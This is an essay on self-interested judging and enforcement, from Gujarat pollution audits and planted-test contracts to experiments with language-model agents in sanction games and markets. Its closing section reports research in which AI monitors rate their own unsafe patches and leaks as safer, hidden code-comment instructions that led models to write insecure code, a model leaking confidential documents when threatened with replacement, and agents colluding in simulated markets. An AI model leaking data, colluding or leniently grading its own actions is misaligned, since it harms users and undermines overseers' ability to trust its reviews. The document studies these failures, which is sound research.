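Companies usually hire their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they know of no audit market that works differently. An evaluator hired by an AI developer to test its models has the same incentive. In 2009 an Indian regulator that distrusted the audits it received asked researchers for help. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the arrangement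 for half the plants in an experiment, and measured the effects on the audits and on pollution.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which had to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The court's safeguards look strict on paper, since a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports.

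Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so auditors must often have skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. Roughly half kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

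Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited plants that had hired their own auditors, and the results showed how dishonest auditing was under the old system. The auditors reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% above it.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
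| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means 75% to 100% of the limit, where an auditor would put an invented reading to avoid attention. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, though the 39% shows that some auditors were still inventing numbers.

The same auditing firms reported differently under the two systems, so better auditors joining the new scheme does not explain the result. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and fifteen in the second. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned them to the plant.

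When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors than at comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of this difference. The drop in air pollution and the 2.7-point rise in the share of readings within the limit were both small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the overall effect, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings.

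Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution, and the deterrence condition explains why. Honest audits raised the chance of detection for every violator, but the regulator decided the size of the penalty, and plants slightly over the limit had little to fear. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit.

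The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. But the bonus alone was too small to make honest work profitable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor saved about $520 per audit by skipping the measurements and lost only $350 by falling from the best-paid group to the worst-paid. Auditors had also become more honest in the first year, before accuracy pay existed. They probably feared losing their licences or the next year's assignments, and they no longer had to please the plant.

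A higher fee without the checks would probably have achieved little, because auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

The regulator later adopted random assignment across the state. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports that software has matched auditors to plants since 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can choose. J-PAL also reports a 28% fall in air and water pollution, but that figure combines a clear fall in water pollution with a change in air pollution that may be due to chance.

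The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors, in which case someone would have to check the colleges too.

### Testing the monitor with planted violations

If every inspector needs another to watch him, the chain never ends. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor himself responsible for looking. Rahman's 2010 draft explains the contract using a restaurant as an example.

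Ann owns the restaurant but is too busy to count the till, so she hires Bob to count it every night and tell her if money is missing. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count. If she pays him extra for reporting a shortage, he will report one every night without opening the till.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till herself on some nights. She then pays Bob only if his report matches what she did: a shortage if she took money, and no shortage if she didn't. Bob can therefore be sure of his wage only by counting the money.

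Suppose that Ann plants a shortage with probability *m*, that counting costs Bob *c*, and that nobody else steals. If tests are rarer than one night in two, a lazy Bob does best by always reporting that nothing is missing, and he earns the wage *w* with probability 1 − *m*. If he counts, he always earns it but bears the cost. He therefore counts if *w* − *c* is at least *w*(1 − *m*), or

*w ≥ c / m*

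If counting costs him $1 and Ann tests him one night in ten, the wage must be at least $10. At exactly $10, he makes $9 a night on average whether he counts or guesses. If Ann tested him one night in five, the wage would only have to be at least $5.

Ann can save much more by paying different amounts for the two correct answers, as in another of Rahman's examples. With the same one-in-ten tests, she could pay $10 when Bob catches a planted shortage and $1.11 when he correctly reports none. He would earn about $2 a night by counting, or $1 after subtracting $1 for his effort. He would also earn $1 on average by always reporting a shortage or by never reporting one. Paying slightly more for both answers would make counting his best choice and cost Ann about a fifth of the flat wage.

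Real thefts cause a problem because Bob cannot tell them from tests. Suppose a waiter steals from the till on one night in five, whether or not Ann is testing. Over 100 nights, an average of ten will have a planted shortage and 18 will have only a real one. If Bob reports every shortage under the original contract, he earns his wage on the ten planted nights but loses it on the other 18, because Ann took nothing on those nights and expected him to report no shortage. He does better by staying silent, and if he plans to stay silent whatever he finds, he has no reason to count.

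In general, if *r* is the chance of a real theft, Bob reports a shortage only if it is more likely planted than real:

*m > (1 − m) × r*

Even when he does report, he loses money by being honest. If real thefts happen one night in 20 and tests one night in ten, his minimum flat wage rises from $10 to about $18 to make up for the nights when he loses his pay by telling the truth. The contract therefore works best where violations are rare, and it fails in a restaurant where theft is common unless Ann changes it.

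Ann could plant more shortages, but with real thefts one night in five, she would have to test Bob more than one night in six. She would do better to count the till herself whenever he reports a shortage she did not cause, and pay him if he is right. His minimum wage then falls back to $10. The colleges in Gujarat did something similar by measuring the pollution again, so an honest auditor lost nothing by reporting a real violation. Duflo and colleagues describe the repeat visits as a good substitute for Rahman's planted changes, because pollution varies on its own.

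Many organisations already plant tests for their workers. Rahman mentions airport security officials who put images of bombs on baggage screeners' displays, and police departments that dropped wallets near patrol officers to see whether they would hand in all the money. Companies that pay online workers to judge images include some images whose quality the company already knows. Developers can test AI monitors in the same way by planting known violations.

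These tests don't need a second monitor, because the tester already knows the right answer. Rahman also shows that some of Bob's disobedience is harmless. If Bob weighs the coins instead of counting them, and his reports stay exactly as accurate whatever Ann does to the till, she can't detect the change but doesn't need to.

Ann pays the wage herself, so somebody may still need to check her. When Bob reports that nothing is missing, she could save money by falsely claiming that she had planted a shortage. She could prevent this by writing down each evening whether she has planted one and leaving the sealed note with someone else. Rahman's main model assumes that both sides can verify what she did.

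Collusion is more serious, and Rahman admits that the contract does not prevent it. In another version, an owner sometimes secretly tells a worker to shirk and pays a monitor for noticing. If the worker tells the monitor when this happens, the monitor can collect his pay without watching. Planted tests catch monitors who do not look, but work poorly against monitors who are friends with the people they watch.

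### Lenient judges and frightened witnesses

Supervisors often give lenient reviews to people they like. *Delegating performance evaluation* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2020) cites evidence of such leniency going back to the 1920s, and newer evidence that it depends on how close supervisors are to their employees. An organisation could pay supervisors more for bad reviews, but they would then profit from finding fault, like the Ohio mayor who earned $12 for a conviction.

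Letina and colleagues propose fixing the number of rewards in advance. Suppose a supervisor has ten employees and must hand out exactly nine $20 bonuses. She cannot reward everyone, so if one employee has slacked, she may as well leave him out. Slacking then raises his chance of losing the bonus from 10% to 100%, which costs him $18 on average, more than the $10 cost of effort in the earlier example. But this assumes she has no favourites, and somebody loses the bonus even if all ten worked hard. An employer may accept that in order to motivate people, but a court with a fixed number of fines would have to punish an innocent farmer in any year when everybody mended their hedges.

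People also stay silent because they are afraid. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), an authority relies on a witness to report misconduct, and the accused can threaten to retaliate against her. He never sees her report, but he sees whether the authority intervenes. If it intervenes only after a complaint, he can infer from any intervention that she complained.

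The village faces this problem if its constable inspects hedges only when a neighbour complains. Suppose complaining is worth $100 to the neighbour, and the farmer threatens to damage the neighbour's property if the constable comes. Each dollar of damage costs the farmer a dollar in effort and risk, and he always carries out his threats. The table shows how much damage he must threaten to keep the neighbour quiet, and what the threat costs him on average if the neighbour stays quiet.

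| Chance of a visit after a complaint | Chance of a visit without one | Damage he must threaten | Average cost to the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | $125 | $0 |
| 80% | 20% | $167 | $33 |
| 80% | 40% | $250 | $100 |
| 60% | 30% | $333 | $100 |

In the first row, a silent neighbour is perfectly safe, and the farmer can intimidate the neighbour without ever having to carry out his threat. Random visits make silence less safe, so the farmer must threaten more damage. He must also carry out the threat sometimes even though the neighbour said nothing.

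The last two rows cost the farmer the same, because a complaint doubles the chance of a visit in both. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find more generally that, for a given level of misconduct, what witnesses report depends on the ratio between the chances of a visit with and without a complaint. The village may therefore prefer to ignore some complaints, as in the last row. This protects the neighbour as much as the third row does, with fewer visits to farms that nobody has complained about.

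Silence also makes a policy hard to judge, because it can mean either that every hedge is sound or that the neighbours are too scared to complain. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend first adding enough random inspections that people start complaining, then raising the chances of inspection with and without a complaint in proportion until the misconduct stops.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013) describe a possible example from British accounting in an earlier version of the paper. Until about 2004, the panel that reviewed the accounts of listed companies investigated only after a complaint. It then began investigating many companies each year whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of four a year to 50. A company's own auditor is often the person best placed to complain, and after the change an investigation no longer pointed so clearly to the auditor as the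 source of a complaint. But accounting rules were also changing across Europe at the time, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case only a suggestive anecdote.

Random inspections also conceal the identity of a neighbour who makes a false complaint out of a grudge. A refundable deposit would discourage some false complaints, as long as the village keeps depositors' names secret. If the constable inspects the hedge himself before anyone imposes a fine, an honest farmer loses some time but no money.

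### The case against strict independence

All these precautions have drawbacks, which may sometimes outweigh their benefits. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim against judging one's own cause a misleading half-truth. American public institutions routinely depart from it. Most state legislatures set their own pay, federal judges rule on laws about judges' salaries, and each Supreme Court justice decides whether he or she is too biased to hear a case. Vermeule argues that impartiality is one good among several, so showing that someone has a stake in a decision does not settle who should make it.

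Sometimes nobody impartial is available, and taking the decision away from one interested party only hands it to another. If judges could not rule on their own salaries, for example, the legislature would have the last word, and it could cut the pay of judges who annoyed it.

An independent enforcer can also lack expertise. Suppose that an outsider who knows nothing about cattle acquits 20% of the guilty and convicts 20% of the innocent. The neighbour recognises the farmer's herd and acquits only 2% of the guilty, but because of his grudge he convicts 20% of the innocent, the same share as the outsider. With the $4,000 fine and a one-in-four chance of tracing the cows, leaving the gap rather than mending the hedge adds $600 to the farmer's expected fines if the outsider judges and $780 if the neighbour does. Mending costs $700, so the farmer has a financial reason to mend the hedge only if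 the biased neighbour is the judge.

The village can often get round this by having the neighbour give evidence and the outsider judge it. Gujarat's reform also kept using specialists. Many of the same audit firms did the same work, and the reform changed only how they were chosen, paid and checked. Where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time.

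Vermeule's point about initiative resembles Locke's remark that people are negligent in other people's cases. Officials with something to gain may work harder, and an outsider on a flat salary may do nothing. But people can be motivated without a stake in the verdict. Bob gains nothing from a theft, yet he counts the till because Ann pays him for accuracy. Paying for accuracy requires an answer that someone can check, which many disputes about fault don't have.

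Cost is easier to measure. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner water and air. They say these figures rest on strong assumptions. An outsider is poor value in a small dispute, since few villages would spend $300 on a hearing over $50 of corn. The village could let the neighbour decide such cases under a published list of penalties, and hear an appeal only if the farmer pays a deposit, which he would get back if he won.

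Vermeule is right that independence has drawbacks, but they depend on which part of enforcement is made independent. Replacing a knowledgeable judge may lose expertise, while sending fines to a common fund keeps that expertise but may leave the judge with less reason to take on cases. An institution that cannot bring in an outside judge can still stop its own judge from keeping the fines.

### Letting victims decide

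Supporters of restorative justice raise a different objection, that outsiders take a dispute away from the people it concerns. In a restorative meeting, the victim and the offender discuss the harm, usually with a facilitator, and try to agree how the offender will repair it. The neighbour knows better than any judge which corn he needed for the winter. The farmer can explain that a storm broke the hedge the night before, and the neighbour may believe him once they are talking. On this view, victims can judge their own cases well because they know what they lost and what would put it right.

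Some laboratory evidence suggests that a victim with good options may be more moderate than Locke expected. Victims in FeldmanHall and colleagues' game usually preferred compensation to punishment, and victims in Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma imposed penalties that were smaller on average than the harm they had suffered.

However, the victim in a restorative meeting does not judge the case alone. The offender has usually admitted the offence already, and both people have to accept the agreement. This answers Hobbes's objection to letting only one party judge. If the farmer denies that the cows were his, the meeting can do little and somebody else has to decide.

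An agreement that only repairs the harm may also deter too little, because the farmer does better to leave the gap and pay for the corn when he is caught. The two men could settle the $1,000 for the corn between themselves, and an outsider could fine the farmer another $3,000, payable to the common fund. Locke separates reparation from punishment in the same way.

Intimidation can affect private settlements as well as silence witnesses. A farmer could frighten his neighbour into accepting $100 for $1,000 worth of lost corn, and the agreement would look voluntary. The village could have an outsider value the damage in a random sample of settlements, including ones nobody has complained about, so that the farmer cannot treat a visit as proof that his neighbour talked.

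## Sanctions among AI agents

Researchers have begun to put AI agents in the villagers' position. Each agent runs on a language model, which is prompted in every round with what has happened so far and replies with its next move. The usual test is a public goods game with a sanctioning stage, like the one Anderson and Putterman's students played. The agents put tokens into a common pot, which the experimenters multiply and share equally among them. Each agent can then spend its own tokens to take tokens away from others.

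Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran this game for 15 rounds with seven agents at a time. Each round, every agent gets 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and 20 more that it can spend on sanctions. The experimenters multiply contributions by 1.6. If all seven share one pot, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of all 20. A token spent on punishment takes three from the target, and a token spent on a reward gives the target one. If each of the other six spent one token punishing a free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18 tokens, more than it gained by not contributing.

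The agents can also avoid sanctions altogether, since each one chooses at the start of every round between a group that allows punishments and rewards and a group that allows neither. Their labels change every round, so no agent can pursue a grudge against another. The prompts give the rules and the history but set no goal.

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
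|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (late rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
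| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed 27% to 63% of their tokens, compared with 69% to 94% for the traditional models.

Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Punishment can therefore destroy more tokens than cooperation produces. Given its average contribution, o3-mini at the high setting should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round, but it earned 37, so punishment must have destroyed about ten tokens per agent per round. The agents would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. The o3-mini and o1-preview figures each come from a single run.

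The agents also had to explain their choices. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini's explanation was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct. Llama's explanation for contributing all 20 tokens was partly that this would raise its own payoff, which is true only if the others respond with rewards or larger contributions. Agents that became more cooperative gave cooperation as a reason 63 percentage points more often than agents whose contributions collapsed. However, these explanations are also text generated by the models, and may not describe what produced the choices.

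These runs date from early 2025, and the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is less clear among newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in four games that reward selfish play. With no mechanism to encourage cooperation, the recent models nearly always played selfishly, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, which never free-rode in the earlier study, did so about 80% of the time in *CoopEval*'s public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points in a game played once, so the instructions and the set-up may matter as much as the model.

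The experiment had no peer punishment. Cooperation improved most when players could agree beforehand on payments that depended on how each of them played. These agreements recovered about 80% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 7% with no mechanism. Under such a contract, a wrongdoer can owe the other players money, but they can't profit from a false accusation because the software tracks every move and makes the payments.

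### How agents respond to the price of punishment

Having to pay to punish deters language models less than it deters people. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants running on four models. Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another and could pay to wipe out the divider's earnings. The price varied by round, from 0 to 9 of the participant's own 10 points.

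People punished more when the split was more unequal and less when punishing cost more. The models punished more often than people. Their rate of punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. Most were less sensitive to the price than people were, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose. A deposit meant to discourage petty accusations would do little to stop an accuser that behaved like GPT-3.5.

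Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3. It punished readily as a bystander, but in the public goods game it used almost only rewards. The bystander study, by Liu and colleagues, didn't let agents give rewards, so an agent that objected to a split could only punish or do nothing.

Punishment can also make a group poorer while its members contribute more. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four different models in a public goods game with punishment. Letting them send one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average earnings from 184 tokens to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the drop in earnings to both exploitation and punishment of agents that had signalled cooperation. But exploitation only moves tokens between players, so the fall in the average must come from punishment.

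### Punishing the agents that contribute

Some people punish those who contribute most, and some language models do too. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (draft, June 2026). Groups of four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each. Each token put in the pot returned 0.4 to every member, so its contributor lost 0.6. An agent could then assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three.

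To measure whom the agents punished, Teo used the slope of punishment received against the target's contribution. A positive slope means agents that contributed more received more punishment. Model size is in billions of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers.

| Model size | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
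| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 9.78 | 9.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 12.99 | 10.79 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 11.45 | 9.12 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 15.56 | 13.59 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 12.47 | 10.29 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 8.01 | 7.50 |

If the slopes count punishment points, an agent of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that contributed ten extra tokens lost six on the contribution itself and about 19 in additional penalties. Only agents of the largest model clearly punished low contributors. For them, each extra token contributed saved 0.75 tokens in penalties and lost 0.6, so contributing left an agent slightly better off. The agents still contributed no more than they did without punishment, whereas people in comparable experiments contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round when punishment is possible.

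The prompt may be partly responsible. The version in the table had no instruction to earn as many tokens as possible, whereas people in laboratory experiments are paid their earnings in money.

The agents do not seem to punish contributors out of revenge. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to what it handed out in the next. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models also punished high contributors in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge.

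Teo then called the same sanction a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment". No name consistently raised or lowered contributions. With the 14-billion model, final contributions were highest under "punishment" (10.7) and lowest under "points" (5.9). With the 7-billion model, they were highest under "fee" (16.0) and lowest under "punishment" (12.6). Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, not the connotation of the word, holds contributions down. The inconsistent order across models rules out a general dislike of harsh words, but the gap of nearly five tokens within the 14-billion model suggests either that the label matters less regularly or that the results are noisy.

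Teo treats the slopes as a secondary finding that needs replication, because they change direction with model size and vary considerably with the wording. The program that read the agents' answers recorded a zero whenever it found no number, so the true amount of punishment may be higher. Teo thinks this hardly affects the slopes, though zeros scattered at random would flatten them.

### Handing sanctions to a fixed rule

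Other designs change who holds the power to punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections to the public goods game. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) takes the power to punish away from the agents entirely.

The agents run two competing firms and are prompted to maximise long-run profit. Each round, both firms decide how much to make of two products, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms cannot communicate, but they can divide the market if each leaves one product to the other. In the experiment, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash competed against copies of themselves or against one another.

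The rules are set out in a governance graph, a published map of the states a firm can be in and the steps between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended, and then back to active. A program with no language model in it checks output figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A second program imposes the penalty the graph prescribes and records it in a permanent log. Fines rise from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. After two clean rounds, a firm earns a credit that reduces its next fine.

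These sanctions are independent but not costly by the definitions used for human judges, because the program gains nothing from a conviction and nobody gives anything up to impose a sanction.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same deterrence condition as Bentham's successors, which explains why the fines rise. Suppose a firm would earn $1,000 a round by competing and $1,300 by dividing the market. A fine of 35% of the $1,300 is $455, which offsets the $300 gain on average only if the chance of being fined is at least 66%. With a 75% fine, or $975, the chance must be at least 31%, and with a 100% fine, at least 23%.

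They ran 90 markets under each of three regimes. In the second, the prompt contained a written ban on collusion but nothing enforced it.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Markets with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban did almost nothing to reduce collusion, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings of models.

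Suspensions cannot explain much of the improvement. Severe collusion occurred in 45 markets without rules and five with the graph, but the program suspended firms only 12 times, so most of the improvement must have come from firms that were still free to collude. The program also issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 markets, so the threat of sanctions alone seldom deterred firms.

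The fines may not explain the whole effect either. Every round, each firm received a notice that reported its status and advised it to diversify across products. The written ban had also told firms not to specialise, but it did not repeat this instruction alongside a record of penalties. A test with the notices but no fines would separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

It is also unclear how much customers would gain. The program looks for specialisation and concentration, and the collusion score measures the same two things. Firms could satisfy both the program and the score by making some of each product while still holding back total output. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that fall. A firm that can make one product more cheaply also has an honest reason to concentrate on it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms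 low, but they do not report how many fines were imposed on innocent firms.

### Agent-paid and top-down sanctions in one market

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared several kinds of enforcement in a simulated barter market. Each of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, made one of three goods. An agent lost one point for each unit it made and gained three for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to care only about their own points. Between rounds 51 and 151, they added 16 programmed cheats that always took the goods and delivered nothing.

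Under agent-paid sanctions, any agent could anonymously spend one point to take three from another. Under top-down governance, a program adapted from the governance graph warned and fined agents that cheated often or traded too little, then suspended them for three rounds. The table shows the average points an honest agent earned.

| | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
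| Neutral mediator carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Top-down governance | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agent-paid sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the last-place finish of the market with agent-paid sanctions to free-riding, with each agent leaving punishment to others. Their own figures make this doubtful. If nobody had used the sanctions, this market should have performed much like the one with messages only, but it was already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. Agents may instead have punished too much. Each point spent on punishment destroys four in total, so the whole shortfall could be explained if each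 agent spent about two-thirds of a point per round. Ng and Shen do not report how many sanctions the agents imposed. They also ran each market only once, so the result could be due to chance.

The court's result is equally puzzling. The fee for filing a complaint was one point, and a victim who won received three, for a net gain of two. The adjudicator checked a public record of trades, so a justified complaint should have been fairly safe. Ng and Shen nevertheless say that the fee and the fine for false complaints deterred agents from filing.

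Top-down governance did no better than messages alone until agents programmed always to cheat arrived. After that, the market with governance held steady while the market with only messages declined. Fines could not deter these agents, so if governance protected honest agents, it probably did so by suspending the cheats. The mediator did better still because it prevented cheating. When both sides handed a trade to it, neither could keep the goods without delivering.

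### What counts as a penalty for an AI agent

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists three kinds of penalty for AI agents: a lower reward or score, the loss of tools or communication channels, and temporary or permanent exclusion from dealings with other agents.

A lower reward affects an agent differently depending on whether it is still learning. In *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), simulated agents learn from a reward that includes a penalty for defecting, and the agents that cooperate lose nothing by it. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar experiment with pricing programs, in which collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. The penalty changes the program itself, so it is closer to training than to a threat.

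The language models in the market experiments did not learn in that way. Fines appeared as a line in a model's next prompt, and they mattered only to the extent that the model acted on an instruction to earn money or points. The fall in collusion under the governance graph suggests that fines could still deter the models. But the same fine might have no effect on an agent whose instructions don't mention earnings, or one that puts another task ahead of earnings.

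Removing an agent's tools or access incapacitates it, whatever it is trying to achieve. This sanction also deters if the agent, or the company running it, expects the loss and wants to avoid it. However, a suspended agent cannot do useful work either.

All of these penalties depend on the offender remaining the same agent. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly and relaunch it with a clean record for almost nothing. If starting again costs *r*, a penalty *S* larger than *r* deters no better than one equal to *r*, and the deterrence condition becomes

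*p × min(S, r) > g*

where *p* is the chance of a penalty and *g* is the gain from the violation. If a new identity costs $50, even certain detection and a $4,000 fine will not deter a violation worth $100. The penalty has to reach someone who cannot be copied, such as the company running the agent, perhaps through a deposit that it pays before the agent may trade.

Identifying the offender can also be difficult. Idowu and colleagues note that collusion may emerge from how several agents interact, with no clear evidence that any of them intended it.

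### Testing agents for self-serving judgement

These experiments provide little evidence on whether AI agents judge their own cases unfairly. In the public goods games, every member of a group loses when another contributes too little, so all the punishers are second parties, while in Liu and colleagues' experiment they are all third parties. Fehr and Fischbacher compared the penalties that human victims and bystanders imposed for the same offence, but neither of these designs does so. The governance graph removes the agents' judgement altogether, so its success does not show that their judgement was biased.

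Ng and Shen's market comes closest to allowing a comparison between how victims and bystanders punish, because both could pay to punish the same cheat. A record of who punished whom, and how heavily, would make the comparison possible, but Ng and Shen do not report one.

A direct test would give one model the same dispute several times, as the victim, the accused and a bystander, and ask for a verdict and a penalty each time. The facts would have to be open to argument, because people's self-serving bias shrinks when the facts and the rule are clear. In most of these games, a contribution is a recorded number. An agent that punishes a rival for contributing 2 tokens out of 20 may be too harsh, but the amount contributed is not in dispute.

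## AI monitors that grade their own actions

Researchers have already run part of this test by having models judge actions presented as their own. AI agents often judge their own conduct. For example, a coding agent reviews a change it wrote to a program, or an assistant rates whether an email it drafted is safe to send. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate the same action both when it was presented as their own work and when it was presented as something a user had brought to them.

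Developers have practical reasons to let an agent review its own actions. They only have to add a question when the agent finishes, without choosing a second model or deciding what to show it. The review also takes little compute, because a model can store its calculations for text it has already processed (in what engineers call a KV cache) and reuse them for the next question. Suppose an agent has worked through 50,000 words of files and messages, and the review question is 100 words long. The agent has to process only those 100 extra words, while a reviewer that starts afresh with the whole record has to process 50,100.

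When an AI agent grades its own actions, its rating can decide whether new code goes into a product, whether the agent revises its work, or whether an action happens at all. The sanction is usually a blocked action, so a lenient rating lets a harmful action go ahead.

### The same action in two conversations

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. A language model processes a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. Khullar and colleagues used these markers to change who seemed to have acted. In the baseline format, the action appears in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the follow-up format, the action appears in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-reply format, the model acts and rates the action in one turn.

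Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from August 2025. (The paper names eleven, but its ranking of models leaves out GPT-4o.) In one task, the models wrote patches, or small code changes, for real bug reports from open-source projects, and the projects' tests showed which patches worked. In another, the researchers hid instructions to write something insecure in code comments that looked like notes from the maintainers. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, so every patch in this task was unsafe.

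The computer-use tasks included 200 ready-made scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. There was also a simulated office in which a model threatened with replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. Since approval rates can't exceed 100%, it must have approved at most 20% of these patches in a fresh conversation. In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own action. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found that models forced to click a phishing link rated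 the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a monitor separates working code from broken code. AUROC is the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests above a randomly chosen patch that fails them, with a tie counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

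When the monitor rated its own code, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 after a follow-up question and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. This means it misordered about 1 in 100 pairs of working and broken patches in a fresh conversation, and 11 in 100 in the same reply. No change to the pass mark would fully restore its accuracy, because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

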